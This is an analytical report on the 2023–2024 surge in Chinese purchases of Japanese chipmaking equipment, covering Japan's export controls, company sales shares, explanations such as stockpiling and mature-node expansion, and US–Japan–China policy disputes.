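# Chinese stockpiling and the surge in Japanese chip-tool makers' China sales, 2023–2024

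## The companies, Japan's July 2023 export rules and the sales figures

Chip factories, or fabs, buy their machines from a fairly small group of makers, most of them in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. In 2023 and 2024, fabs in China bought so much Japanese equipment that China accounted for 40 to 50 percent of sales at three Japanese makers: Tokyo Electron, Screen Holdings and Kokusai Electric. At Tokyo Electron and Screen, that was about twice the share of a year earlier. Sales to China might have been expected to fall, because Japan had just announced export controls on advanced chipmaking tools, alongside similar American and Dutch rules. People still disagree about the cause of the rise (stockpiling against future bans, a real expansion of Chinese chipmaking, or weak sales in other countries) and about whether Japan should sell China less.

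Most of the argument depends on the China share, the percentage of a company's total sales in a period that went to customers in China. Most Japanese companies close their books at the end of March, but the names for these financial years vary. Tokyo Electron calls the twelve months that ended in March 2024 "fiscal 2024", while the Japanese press calls them "fiscal 2023". Writing "year to March 2024" avoids the confusion.

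### What the four companies make

A fab builds circuits on a silicon wafer by repeating a cycle of steps many times. It lays down a thin film, coats the film with a light-sensitive resist, projects a pattern onto the resist through a mask, develops the resist, etches away the uncovered material and cleans the wafer. The machines for these steps are called front-end tools, and those that test, cut and package the finished chips are called back-end tools.

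Tokyo Electron is the largest of these Japanese makers and its tools cover more of the chip production cycle than the others' do. Its *有価証券報告書* (2024), the annual securities report that Japanese law requires of listed companies, lists coater/developers, which spread the resist and later develop it; etching, deposition and cleaning machines; and wafer probers, which test chips before the wafer is cut. The company's sales in the year to March 2024 were ¥1,830.5 billion.

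Screen is best known for machines that clean wafers, which chipmakers do between most other production steps. It also sells printing equipment, display-making machines and tools for circuit boards. Chip tools accounted for ¥417.7 billion of the group's ¥504.9 billion in sales, or 83 percent, according to SCREEN Holdings' *Consolidated Financial Report for the Fiscal Year Ended March 31, 2024* (2024).

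Kokusai Electric specialises in deposition, the laying down of thin films, and much of its business is in furnaces that treat many wafers at once. It grew out of the film-deposition business of Hitachi Kokusai Electric, a subsidiary of the conglomerate Hitachi, according to its *有価証券報告書* (2024).

Lasertec makes inspection machines, mainly for the masks that carry a chip's pattern. Fortune (2024) called it "little-known" and said it specialises in checking chip designs made with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which the most advanced lithography uses. In 2017 Lasertec released the first machine to inspect blank EUV masks with EUV light, and in 2019 the first for patterned EUV masks. Its own figures, given below, offer little support for commentators' frequent grouping of it with the other three as a company that depends on China.

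### How the export rule works

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Japanese and Dutch companies could still supply equipment for many of the same manufacturing steps, so Washington asked both governments to follow. Japan announced its plan on 31 March 2023. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which issues Japan's export licences, published the order on 23 May, and it took effect on 23 July. The Dutch government published its own rules on 30 June, and they took effect on 1 September. The Dutch rules mainly affected ASML's lithography machines.

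Some press accounts put the start of Japan's controls in June 2023. The dates of 23 May and 23 July come from *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a translation of the three METI documents by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

METI added 23 kinds of equipment to its control list: 11 for deposition, 4 for lithography, 3 for etching, 3 for cleaning, 1 for annealing (heating the wafer to repair or change its material) and 1 for inspection. Each entry describes a machine by the technology it uses or by a performance threshold. Exporters need a METI licence before shipping a machine that matches any entry, whatever the destination. The new rule doesn't affect other machines.

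The order does not mention China, and CSIS stresses that the controls apply to every country, despite press speculation that China was the target. But the licensing burden varies widely by destination. For 42 trusted destinations, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, METI offers a simpler procedure in which one licence can cover many shipments. China is not among the 42, so a Japanese company that wants to sell a listed machine there must apply case by case, with no assurance of approval.

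METI set the thresholds around advanced production, so the new requirement did not cover most tools for mature nodes, the older and less dense generations of chips. A Japanese maker could therefore obey the rule and still sell far more to China than before. NBC DFW, a Texas television station that carried a CNBC report, described the Japanese equipment going to China as mainly for mature-node chips, which are used in cars rather than in smartphones or AI training.

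Tokyo Electron's accounts do not show how much of its China business needed a licence. The company reports sales by region and, separately, splits them between new machines and a second category of parts, service, upgrades and used machines. Neither breakdown separates controlled from uncontrolled tools, so readers cannot calculate the rule's direct cost from the accounts.

### China shares and sales in yen

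The table combines the shares of sales that the companies reported to investors with yen amounts from their filings. Each yen amount marked "about" is the share multiplied by the company's total sales for the period.

| Company | Period | China share | China sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Electron | Year to March 2023 | 23.9% | ¥527.4 billion |
| Tokyo Electron | Year to March 2024 | 44.4% | ¥813.3 billion |
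| Tokyo Electron | April–June 2023 | 39.3% | about ¥154 billion |
| Tokyo Electron | July–September 2023 | about 43% | about ¥184 billion |
| Tokyo Electron | October–December 2023 | about 47% | about ¥218 billion |
| Tokyo Electron | January–March 2024 | about 47% | about ¥257 billion |
| Tokyo Electron | April–June 2024 | 49.9% | – |
| Tokyo Electron | July–September 2024 | 41.3% | – |
| Tokyo Electron | October–December 2024 | low 40s | – |
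| Screen | Year to March 2023 | 19% | about ¥88 billion |
| Screen | Year to March 2024 | 43% | about ¥217 billion |
| Screen | April–June 2023 | 23% | about ¥23 billion |
| Screen | July 2023–March 2024 | about 48% | about ¥194 billion |
| Screen | April–June 2024 | 51% | – |
| Kokusai Electric | 2023–2024 | from over 40% towards 50% | – |
| Lasertec | Year to June 2024 | probably below 17% | probably below ¥37 billion |

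Tokyo Electron's figure for October–December 2023 is the year's ¥813.3 billion minus the other three quarters, and Screen's figure for July 2023 to March 2024 is its full-year figure minus April–June. Rounding in the published shares could move either figure by about a percentage point.

NBC DFW and others put China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales at 23 percent for the year to March 2023, while the regional table in the company's filing works out at 23.9 percent. The difference is unimportant, and the most likely reason for it is display-making equipment. Tokyo Electron reported this equipment as a separate segment until March 2023 and then merged it with chip tools, so an older figure may cover chip tools alone.

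China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales almost doubled, partly because the company's total sales fell by 17 percent. Its sales to China rose by 54 percent in the same year, from ¥527.4 billion to ¥813.3 billion, which is still a very large increase for one country in one year. In January–March 2024 alone, the company sold nearly half as much to China as in the whole of the year to March 2023.

Screen's China sales rose more steeply, to about two and a half times their earlier level, while its total sales rose 9.6 percent. The yen amounts for Screen are less certain than those for Tokyo Electron because its results report has no yen figure for China, only a remark that chip-tool sales rose in China and North America and fell in Taiwan and Europe. NBC DFW gives the 19 and 43 percent as shares of total sales. If they are shares of chip-tool sales instead, the amounts would be closer to ¥70 billion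 and ¥180 billion, but the growth would be about the same.

Kokusai Electric's China share did not double, because China already accounted for over 40 percent of its sales before the share moved towards 50. The share rose even though the company's speciality makes up 11 of the 23 entries on METI's list, more than any other company's.

The share of sales from China rose earlier at Tokyo Electron than at Screen. Tokyo Electron's share had reached 39.3 percent by April–June 2023, before the rule took effect, completing about three quarters of its climb from 24 to 44 percent. Screen's share was still 23 percent in that quarter, then averaged about 48 percent over the following nine months. The surge therefore appears to begin before the rule in Tokyo Electron's figures but with the rule in Screen's.

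Part of the explanation may be that sales trail orders. Tokyo Electron books most of the revenue from a machine on delivery and the rest when its engineers have finished installing it. Since these machines take months to build, a delivery in May 2023 probably answers an order from before Japan's announcement in March. Tokyo Electron's contract liabilities, chiefly money that customers had paid before delivery, also rose from ¥102.6 billion to ¥289.2 billion during the year to March 2023 and then stayed level. Screen's rose a year later, from ¥74.7 billion to ¥136.6 billion. These increases are consistent with an early wave of Chinese orders but don't prove one, because neither company breaks the sums down by country.

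"China" in these figures also means a place, not the buyer's nationality. Tokyo Electron assigns sales by the customer's location, so a machine for a foreign-owned fab in China could count as a Chinese sale. Chinese-owned fabs were still the main source of demand, since the company credited investment by local Chinese customers with helping the equipment market recover. Japanese companies name any customer that accounts for at least 10 percent of sales, and for the year to March 2024 Tokyo Electron named only Samsung, at 13 percent, so the 44 percent from China must have come from a fair number of buyers.

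China's share of sales peaked at about half for both companies in April–June 2024. At Tokyo Electron it dropped to 41.3 percent in the next quarter and stayed in the low 40s to the end of the year. The decline was much milder in yen, because total sales had begun to grow again. Tokyo Electron's *有価証券報告書* (2025) shows sales of ¥2,431.6 billion for the year to March 2025, a third more than the year before. That is an average of ¥608 billion a quarter, and 41 percent of it is roughly ¥250 billion, compared with average quarterly China sales of ¥203 billion in the year to March 2024. Screen forecast a China share of 41 percent for the year to March 2025 on total sales of ¥560 billion. That comes to about ¥230 billion, slightly more than the year before, despite a slightly lower share.

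### Lasertec does not fit the pattern

Lasertec's customer figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that 40 to 50 percent of its sales come from China. In its *有価証券報告書* (2024), which covers the year to June 2024, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC accounts for 31.9 percent of sales, Intel for 27.7 percent and Samsung for 23.0 percent. The three together made up 82.6 percent, up from 77.0 percent the year before. All other customers, including Chinese fabs, made up the remaining 17.4 percent, or about ¥37 billion.

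TSMC and Samsung own fabs in China, so Lasertec's China share could have been somewhat higher than 17.4 percent. But to reach even 40 percent, Lasertec would have had to deliver about ¥48 billion more equipment to the three big customers' plants there, which is very unlikely. Its growth has come from EUV mask inspection, and fabs in China have no EUV lithography because ASML is the only supplier and the Dutch government has blocked the exports. An analysis of 2023 sales also suggests a low China share. It grouped China under "Other Asia", which made up about 7 percent of Lasertec's revenue.

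Lasertec saw no surge in China sales either. Its total sales rose by ¥60.7 billion in the year to June 2024, and TSMC, Intel and Samsung accounted for ¥58.7 billion of the increase. Sales to everyone else grew by only ¥2 billion, while China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales was climbing towards half. Lasertec has some business in China, including a service subsidiary in Shanghai, but it does not belong in a list of companies that earn 40 to 50 percent of their sales there.

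### Customs data

Company figures depend on each company's own definitions, but Japanese customs records provide an independent count. They show that China took more than half of Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment in each of the three quarters from July–September 2023, when the rule took effect, to January–March 2024.

China's share of exports in the customs figures, more than half, is higher than its 44 and 43 percent shares of sales at Tokyo Electron and Screen, partly because the customs figures count only goods that leave Japan, while the companies' totals include domestic sales. Excluding domestic sales, China's share in the year to March 2024 was 49 percent at Tokyo Electron and about 52 percent at Screen. These shares don't match the customs figure exactly, since it also covers Japan's other toolmakers and excludes service work done abroad, but they are close enough to suggest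 that the surge was broad across the Japanese industry and that the two companies' reported shares are sound.

China also bought heavily from suppliers outside Japan. It spent about $25 billion on chipmaking equipment from all countries in the first half of 2024, according to figures from SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association, reported by NBC DFW. That was more than the United States, South Korea, Taiwan and Japan spent combined.

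## Why the share rose: stockpiling, mature-chip expansion or weak sales elsewhere

American lawmakers and some industry analysts say that Chinese fabs stockpiled equipment because they feared new controls would cut them off. Tokyo Electron has described customers who were adding real capacity for mature-node chips, as part of China's drive for self-sufficiency. Customers in other countries also cut their spending, which would have raised China's share even if Chinese fabs had bought no more than before. These explanations can all be true. The effect of weak sales elsewhere is the easiest to measure, and the rest of the rise comes from extra Chinese buying, which stockpiling and mature-chip expansion would have to explain.

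### Weak sales outside China

Tokyo Electron's sales outside China fell 39.5 percent, from ¥1,681.6 billion in the year to March 2023 to ¥1,017.2 billion in the year to March 2024. Sales fell in every region other than China. Those to Taiwan and North America more than halved, accounting for about 60 percent of the lost revenue. Much of the loss came from Intel and TSMC, which had bought ¥357.6 billion and ¥320.4 billion of equipment in the year to March 2023. The company names customers that account for at least 10 percent of its total sales, or about ¥183 billion in the year to March 2024, and neither reached that level. Sales to Intel must therefore have fallen by at least 49 percent, and sales to TSMC by at least 43 percent.

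Tokyo Electron points to the end of the pandemic boom in PCs and smartphones. Chipmakers had invested heavily in a short time to meet that demand, then cut back when supply exceeded it. In the company's *TOELY Q4 2024 Earnings Call*, held in May 2024, chief executive Toshiki Kawai said spending on leading-edge production had fallen by more than 40 percent. SEMI (2023) also reported that fab utilisation and capital spending were still declining across the industry in the second half of 2023.

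To see what this did to the China share, suppose that sales outside China had stayed at ¥1,681.6 billion while sales to China rose to ¥813.3 billion, as they did. The share would have been

813.3 ÷ (813.3 + 1,681.6) = 32.6 percent,

instead of 44.4 percent. On this reckoning, growth in China lifted the share by 8.7 percentage points, from 23.9 to 32.6, and the fall elsewhere added the other 11.8.

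The split depends on which change is counted first. If sales to China stay at ¥527.4 billion while sales elsewhere fall, the share rises to 34.1 percent, and the growth in China then takes it to 44.4 percent. In that order, each change contributes 10.3 percentage points, but neither order is more correct. Dividing sales to China by sales elsewhere avoids this problem. That ratio rose 2.55-fold, the product of a 1.54-fold rise in China sales and a 1.65-fold effect from the fall elsewhere. By any of these methods, weak sales elsewhere explain half of Tokyo Electron's rise or slightly more.

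The same calculation gives a different result for Screen and for the industry as a whole. SEMI's annual totals, which cover front-end and back-end tools from all suppliers, show China's spending rising from $28.3 billion in 2022 (SEMI (2023)) to $36.6 billion in 2023 (SEMI (2024)) and $49.6 billion in 2024 (SEMI (2025)). Spending in the rest of the world fell from $79.3 billion to $69.7 billion and then $67.5 billion.

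| | Rise in China share | Share if sales elsewhere had held steady | Part of the rise due to higher sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Electron, years to March 2023 and 2024 | 23.9% to 44.4% | 32.6% | 42–50% |
| Screen, years to March 2023 and 2024 | 19% to 43% | about 37% | about 74–82% |
| World equipment market, 2022 to 2023 | 26.3% to 34.4% | 31.6% | 65–68% |
| World equipment market, 2022 to 2024 | 26.3% to 42.4% | 38.5% | 76–80% |

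Weak sales outside China contributed a lot to the rise in China's share at Tokyo Electron, which depends heavily on leading-edge chipmakers, and less at other toolmakers. They can't explain why China's spending rose by 75 percent in two years.

### Buying ahead of controls

A fab needs a complete set of machines, and one missing machine can hold up all the others. Late delivery of a "bottleneck" machine had just delayed mass production by one or two quarters at a new fab run by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, according to TelecomLead's *SMIC to retain Capex at $6.35 billion for 2023*. If a foreign government might ban exports of a machine next year, buying it now costs little compared with the delay a fab risks by waiting, even if the fab won't need it for some time.

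The most direct charge of stockpiling came from the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Its chairman and senior Democrat wrote in letters to the toolmakers that China was "stockpiling semiconductor manufacturing equipment" to prepare for a long competition with the United States. TrendForce's *TEL Raises Full-year Forecast* (2024) also attributed China's 47 percent share of Tokyo Electron's sales in January–March 2024 to stockpiling ahead of possible US sanctions.

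The best evidence comes from SMIC. According to TelecomLead's *SMIC raises capital expenditure to $6.6 billion*, the company raised its 2022 budget soon after the American controls of October 2022 to prepay for tools due in 2023. It then planned to keep 2023 spending flat at about $6.35 billion, but raised the figure to $7.5 billion in November 2023. According to Pan (2023), in *Tech war*, co-chief executive Zhao Haijun said that geopolitics was making delivery times harder to predict and that SMIC would let suppliers deliver sooner. The Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES wrote that SMIC itself had asked for the early deliveries, taking advantage of the slump, which had shortened suppliers' lead times.

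SMIC had little other business reason to spend more. Its revenue fell by 12.4 percent and its net profit by 61 percent in the first nine months of 2023, according to Yicai Global's *SMIC's Shares Slip After Chinese Chipmaker Reports 78% Drop in Third-Quarter Profit*. SMIC (2023) reported using 77.1 percent of its capacity in July–September, compared with 92 percent in 2022. Zhao did not expect strong growth in 2024 either.

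### Building capacity for mature chips

Tokyo Electron says China's share of its sales rose because customers there were building fabs. In its annual securities report, the company cites China's drive to make more of its own chips, with steady investment in mature-node chips for cars, industrial equipment and connected devices. Its finance chief, Hiroshi Kawamoto, told analysts in May 2024 that this investment had been active all year.

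Kokusai Electric, which serves a different part of the market, saw the same thing. Its chief executive, Fumiyuki Kanai, said that small fabs were "springing up like mushrooms in China", and expected investment in memory, logic and power chips at 28 nanometres and larger. Lim (2023), in *Japan's chipmaking companies can't quit the China chip market*, reported the remark and gave Kokusai's historical China share as 30 percent. The 40 percent at which its surge is usually said to start was already above that level. New small fabs are also consistent with Tokyo Electron's range of Chinese customers, none of which was large enough for the company to name.

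There was already demand for some of the new capacity. DIGITIMES reported that urgent Chinese orders had filled SMIC's 28- and 40-nanometre lines in April–June 2023, when more than a fifth of the company's total capacity was idle. By August 2024, SMIC was speeding up its expansion. Zhao said that its customers were winning business because geopolitics had changed supply chains, according to Caixin Global's *SMIC Accelerates Capacity Buildout as Chip War Intensifies* (2024).

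Chinese chipmakers also had state money to draw on. The select committee counts about $100 billion raised by China's main state chip fund in three rounds since 2014, including about $48 billion in the latest round, plus an estimated $73 billion in direct state funding between 2014 and 2021. State-owned companies accounted for 69 percent of the five largest toolmakers' revenue from China in 2024. These buyers can keep building through a slump that would stop a private chipmaker, which may be why Chinese spending rose while Intel and TSMC were cutting theirs.

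Some of the Chinese demand fell outside "mature chips." Kawamoto also reported that active Chinese investment had raised Tokyo Electron's sales of tools for DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. These tools made up 27 percent of the company's new-equipment sales for the year. China's DRAM makers were trying to catch up with foreign rivals, and export controls cover the more advanced kinds of DRAM.

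Expansion and stockpiling also have overlapping motives. China set targets for making its own chips and chipmaking tools in 2015, long before the broad controls, but every new restriction made self-sufficiency more urgent. A fab that a city government financed in 2023 because it feared sanctions would be both real capacity and a response to the controls.

### What the timing shows

If Chinese fabs were rushing to buy tools before Japan's July 2023 rule took effect, their purchases should have peaked before then and dropped afterward. Tokyo Electron's figures appear at first to fit the first half of that pattern, since China's share had already reached 39.3 percent in April–June 2023.

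In the quarter when China's share first jumped, sales to China in yen were only 17 percent above the previous year's quarterly average, while sales to all other countries were 43 percent below theirs. If sales elsewhere had held at their average, China's share would have been about 27 percent. Most of the early jump therefore came from a slump in sales to other countries. The large increase in Chinese buying came after the rule took effect.

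Industry-wide figures also show the surge coming after March 2023. China spent $5.86 billion on equipment in January–March 2023, down 23 percent from a year earlier, according to SEMI (2023). It spent an average of $10.2 billion a quarter over the rest of the year. Given the lag between order and delivery, many of the mid-2023 purchases must have been ordered before Japan's announcement. SMIC's advance payments in late 2022 suggest that the American controls of October 2022 set off the first wave of early orders.

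Chinese buying did not drop off after the Japanese rule took effect. China spent nearly as much on equipment in the second half of 2024 as in the first. In May 2024, Kawai told analysts that China's share would fall below 40 percent that year, but it was 49.9 percent the next quarter.

This rules out a simple rush to beat Japan's deadline, but buyers may still have feared later rules, and with good reason. Washington tightened its own controls in October 2023, and American politicians and think tanks were proposing to extend them to older equipment. That would give Chinese fabs a reason to hurry to buy tools that needed no special licence. But fear of future rules could explain purchases at almost any time, so the dates only weakly support this explanation.

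The American and Dutch toolmakers are a better check, because Japan's rule did not apply to them. China's share of sales reached 43 percent at Applied Materials in February–April 2024 and 42 percent at KLA in January–March, both up at least 20 percentage points from a year earlier. TrendForce's *China Contributes Over 40% of U.S. Chip Equipment Makers' Revenue* (2024), which drew on the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, added that only their less advanced tools were selling better in China.

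The select committee gathered figures from Applied Materials, KLA, Lam Research, ASML and Tokyo Electron, which together hold an estimated 80 to 85 percent of the chip-tool market. In their 2024 financial years they sold China $38 billion of equipment and services, which was 39 percent of their combined revenue and 66 percent more than in 2022. Such a broad rise can't have come mainly from the Japanese rule, or from Chinese fabs switching from American suppliers to Japanese ones.

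### Telling stockpiling from early delivery

Tokyo Electron described something between stockpiling and ordinary expansion. In May 2024 Kawai said that investment in mature-node capacity had been "pulled forward", and that this had led the company to raise its forecast during the year. On the company's *TOELY Q3 2025 Earnings Call* in February 2025, he said that deliveries to Chinese customers had also been pulled forward.

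Pull-forward means taking early delivery of a machine the fab would have bought anyway. Stockpiling means buying more machines than production needs, in case they become unobtainable. Sales figures look the same whether a fab is pulling purchases forward, stockpiling or expanding on schedule, but differences appear later. A stockpiled machine stays in its crate or stands idle. A machine delivered early goes into a fab already under construction, and the buyer orders less afterwards. Ordinary expansion causes no such drop in orders unless the building programme ends.

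Fab utilisation is of limited use as a test for stockpiling. Capacity figures normally count only installed machines, so equipment in a warehouse doesn't lower utilisation. Low utilisation can also mean that a new fab is still starting up, or that demand is poor, as it was worldwide in 2023. SMIC said its utilisation slipped in July–September because total capacity had grown, while its shipments were rising.

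The growth in SMIC's capacity is more telling. It rose from 714,000 wafers a month at the end of 2022 to 796,000 in July–September 2023, counted as 200-millimetre wafers, so the company was installing a good part of what it bought. Pan's article called the early deliveries hoarding, but Zhao tied them to plants that SMIC had already started, which would make them purchases brought forward. Still, about 180,000 wafers a month of SMIC's capacity stood unused, more than twice what it had added since the end of 2022. The company was installing machines well before it needed their total output, even if its 28- and 40-nanometre lines had been full.

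Newer Chinese chipmakers may have been further from using what they had bought. In February 2025 Kawai said that these customers were "now starting up tools" and checking whether they could begin mass production. He expected China's spending on equipment for chips other than memory to fall by 10 to 20 percent in 2025, mainly because these newer companies would suspend investment. Spending would fall like that if they had taken deliveries early, but also if a building boom was ending.

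The select committee writes of "vast stockpiles" of foreign equipment in China, but its sales data only show how much Chinese companies bought, not how much they left uninstalled. Evidence from SMIC and Tokyo Electron suggests that most of the early buying was of tools for real fabs, ordered sooner than they otherwise would have been.

The amount of early buying is harder to estimate. Kawai put the 2024 world market for wafer fab equipment (WFE), the machines that build circuits on wafers, at about $110 billion, some $10 billion more than the company had expected. Kawai attributed the difference to heavy investment for AI servers and early deliveries to China. Even if early deliveries to China had made up the whole $10 billion, they would have been only about a fifth of China's equipment spending that year, though the original forecast may already have allowed for some early buying. SMIC's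 budget suggests a similar proportion. The $1.15 billion it added in November 2023 was 15 percent of its spending for the year, and it had planned the rest before the surge began.

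## Whether Japan should restrict more: Washington, Tokyo, Beijing and the companies

In July 2024, just after China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales reached half, the Biden administration warned allied governments that it might restrict those sales itself. It planned to use the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), which requires a US licence for foreign-made goods that contain US technology or are made with it. Nearly every complex chipmaking machine contains chips, and most chips are made partly with American technology, so a broad rule could cover almost everything that Tokyo Electron and ASML sell. Tokyo Electron's shares fell nearly 7.5 percent on the news, according to *Semiconductors and the US-Japan Standoff* (Hamamoto, 2026), a commentary by the head of a Japanese export-control software company.

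Servicing was one of Washington's main complaints. American companies may not repair restricted machines already in China, and Fortune (2024) reported that US officials wanted similar limits on Tokyo Electron and ASML. In parallel talks, Washington was asking Japan and the Netherlands to match controls it was planning on more kinds of tools and on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI chips need.

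Japan and the United States also judge licence applications differently. US officials refuse to license the most sensitive exports by default. A Japanese official said in 2023 that Japan would not apply that standard and would allow exports whenever possible, according to Reuters' *As Japan aligns with U.S. chip curbs on China*. Even if both countries control the same machine, they could therefore treat a Chinese order for it differently.

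### From threat to exemption

The threat soon receded. On 31 July, Bloomberg Law's *ASML, Tokyo Electron Dodge New US Chip Export Rules, For Now* (2024) reported that Washington was preparing to exempt Japanese and Dutch toolmakers from the new rule, though the plans could still change.

Beijing was pressing Tokyo too. In early September, Fortune reported that China had threatened to retaliate if Japan tightened its controls, and that Toyota feared losing access to critical minerals that carmakers need. Later that month, the press reported that Washington and Tokyo were close to a deal.

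In October, the leaders of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote privately to the Japanese and Dutch ambassadors. Japan's control list was then 15 months old. The two lawmakers praised both countries as partners and acknowledged the cost of controls, but warned that controls would lose their effect if allies took a year or more to update them.

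In a rule issued on 2 December 2024, the Commerce Department claimed authority over certain foreign-made tools containing US-origin chips, however small the American share of their value. *What Is the MATCH Act?* (Hamamoto 2026) explains that the department exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, on the grounds that their governments could control key tools themselves. The exemption depends on where a machine comes from, not who owns the factory. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, the rule covers tools that subsidiaries of Japanese companies make in countries such as Malaysia and South Korea.

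In January 2025 Japan proposed tighter export restrictions on chip testing and measurement equipment, design software and materials, according to CSIS's *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. It also added 42 Chinese companies to its blacklist, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japan tightens chipmaking export controls amid US-China tech tensions*. The tighter restrictions took effect on 28 May 2025, 22 months after Japan's first chip-tool controls. By early October 2026, METI had made no further additions aimed at chipmaking equipment.

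### Sales to Chinese companies on US lists

The fullest case for tighter Japanese controls is the select committee's report of October 2025. It counts a Chinese company as "restricted" if the company or a known affiliate appears on any of three US lists. Exporters need a licence, which officials often refuse, to supply companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The Treasury's list bars Americans from certain investments, and the Pentagon's identifies companies with ties to China's military.

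In its 2024 financial year, Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion of equipment to companies that were already on one of these lists, about 9 percent of its worldwide revenue. ASML sold them $2.98 billion. Three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, together sold them $786 million, about 1.5 percent of the three companies' combined revenue.

The select committee did not investigate whether any of this was illegal and does not accuse any toolmaker of breaking American, Japanese or Dutch law. A Japanese company usually needs no American licence to ship a machine from Japan to a Chinese company on the Entity List.

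The committee also counted sales to companies that Washington had listed by February 2025, even if they were listed only after buying the machines. This adds several fabs that the committee links to Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that designs AI chips. The table applies the committee's percentages to Tokyo Electron's reported sales in China.

| Tokyo Electron's sales in China | Year to March 2023 | Year to March 2024 |
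|---|---|---|
| All customers | ¥527.4 billion | ¥813.3 billion |
| Companies on a US list at the time of sale | 24.6%, about ¥130 billion | 21.3%, about ¥173 billion |
| Companies on a US list by February 2025 | 47.2%, about ¥249 billion | 51.3%, about ¥417 billion |

About ¥244 billion of the sales in the year to March 2024 therefore went to companies that Washington listed only later. The committee sees this as evidence that restricting companies one by one is too slow, because other Chinese companies can buy the machines before officials identify them. It wants controls on all of China, with the FDPR as a fallback if Japan and the Netherlands refuse to adopt them.

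### Whether American controls move sales to Japan

The committee argues that American controls have shifted business to foreign competitors. The three American toolmakers' sales to companies already on the lists fell by 56 percent between 2022 and 2024, while the combined sales of Tokyo Electron and ASML to such companies more than tripled. Tokyo Electron is the better test of the committee's argument because it competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam in etching and deposition, while ASML faces almost no American competition in lithography.

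Its figures suggest that this effect accounted for a small part of the surge. Tokyo Electron's sales to companies already on the lists grew by about ¥43 billion in the year to March 2024, or 15 percent of the total rise in its China sales. The rest came from customers not yet on any list, to whom American toolmakers could also sell many kinds of machines.

Even 15 percent probably overstates the business that Tokyo Electron took from American rivals. In December 2022, Washington put YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory and a leading customer of all five toolmakers, on the Entity List. Tokyo Electron's sales to YMTC therefore counted as sales to a listed company for less than four months of the year to March 2023, but for all of the following year. That would have raised Tokyo Electron's total sales to listed companies even if YMTC had bought no more than before.

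Some of the sales that American toolmakers lost seem to have moved to other Chinese customers rather than to Japanese competitors. Lam's sales to companies already on the lists fell by about $900 million between its 2023 and 2024 financial years. Over the same period, its sales to all the companies that Washington had listed by February 2025 rose by $2 billion, to $3.7 billion. The committee suspects that new fabs were standing in for the ones already listed.

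American companies lose orders when Washington lists a customer, and Tokyo Electron is well placed to win some of them, even if such orders added little to the surge. If Washington broadened its controls without Japan, Tokyo Electron could take far more orders, which is why the committee wants the allies to act together.

The committee also argues that toolmakers could withstand losing Chinese sales, because chipmakers would build the same fabs elsewhere. It quotes Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, who said that shutting China out might cause "a temporary hiccup" but would not much change demand in 2030. Demand in 2030 would have done little to help Tokyo Electron during the slump in its other markets.

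### Whether mature-node tools help China make AI chips

Japan's controls do not cover most mature-node equipment. The committee objects that many machines are "node-agnostic", meaning fabs use them for both old and advanced chips. US rules keep such machines from listed companies and advanced fabs, but other Chinese fabs can buy them without a licence and might pass them on to those buyers.

The committee's best example involves the Dutch company ASML. After the Netherlands restricted ASML's newer immersion lithography machines in late 2023, Chinese orders for an older model, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled. The buyers said they wanted it for mature chips, such as those at 28 nanometres, but it can also make 7-nanometre chips with more effort and waste. Even in this case, the committee writes only that China "could be diverting" the machines to advanced production, and it does not trace any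 transfers.

Other evidence in the committee's report suggests that the existing controls have held back advanced production. China's capacity for advanced logic chips has grown little since Washington listed SMIC in 2020. The US government estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, while American companies expected to deploy over 14 million AI chips in the United States. Another estimate of Huawei's output was 800,000, falling to about 300,000 in 2026 if high-bandwidth memory remained scarce. If memory is the bottleneck, extra machines for mature logic chips would add little to China's output of AI chips.

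Memory tools may therefore matter more. HBM is made of stacked DRAM, and CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, plans to produce it in volume. All five toolmakers, including Tokyo Electron, sold to a sister company of CXMT that was not on any US list, and the committee says the two companies support each other's work. Chinese investment had raised Tokyo Electron's sales of DRAM tools, and these sales are a more plausible link between the surge and Chinese AI chips than sales of machines for car chips. However, the committee does not show how much of the equipment was used to make HBM.

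In addition to its concerns about AI chips, the committee says that weapons rely heavily on older chips and that allied armed forces could come to depend on Chinese ones. It therefore proposes a ban on every tool that can handle 300-millimetre wafers, the size modern fabs use for chips at about 90 nanometres and below. For Japanese toolmakers, this would go much further than the 2023 rule and cover much of the mature-node business behind the surge.

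### Tokyo's reasons for holding back

The Japanese government has said its controls reflect its own judgement about security, although it developed them in close consultation with Washington. Tokyo Electron says it follows METI's rules. In 2023 it and Kokusai Electric told Reuters they expected those rules to have only a limited effect on their business. All five toolmakers told the select committee that they complied with the export controls that applied to them, or had sufficient procedures to do so.

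Tokyo was seriously worried about Chinese retaliation. On 31 January 2025, Beijing warned that Japan's latest planned controls would disrupt normal trade and hurt companies in both countries (Li, 2025, *China Warns Japan over Tighter Export Controls on Chips*).

China has since used trade measures against Japan, though over a different dispute. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi angered Beijing by suggesting that Japan's military could intervene if China used force against Taiwan. In June 2026 China put 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list and another 20 on a watchlist, according to Hsiao (2026), in *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*. In September it began demanding deposits of up to 99.2 percent on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical chipmakers use to deposit thin films. Beijing called the deposits a provisional anti-dumping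 measure, but Chan and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*, describe the investigation behind them as one of several measures against Japan.

These steps make the fears of 2024 look reasonable. They also weaken the argument that Japan can avoid conflict with China by not restricting chip tools further, since Japan is already suffering some of the harm it hoped to avoid. But China could still do more, particularly by restricting the minerals that Toyota was worried about.

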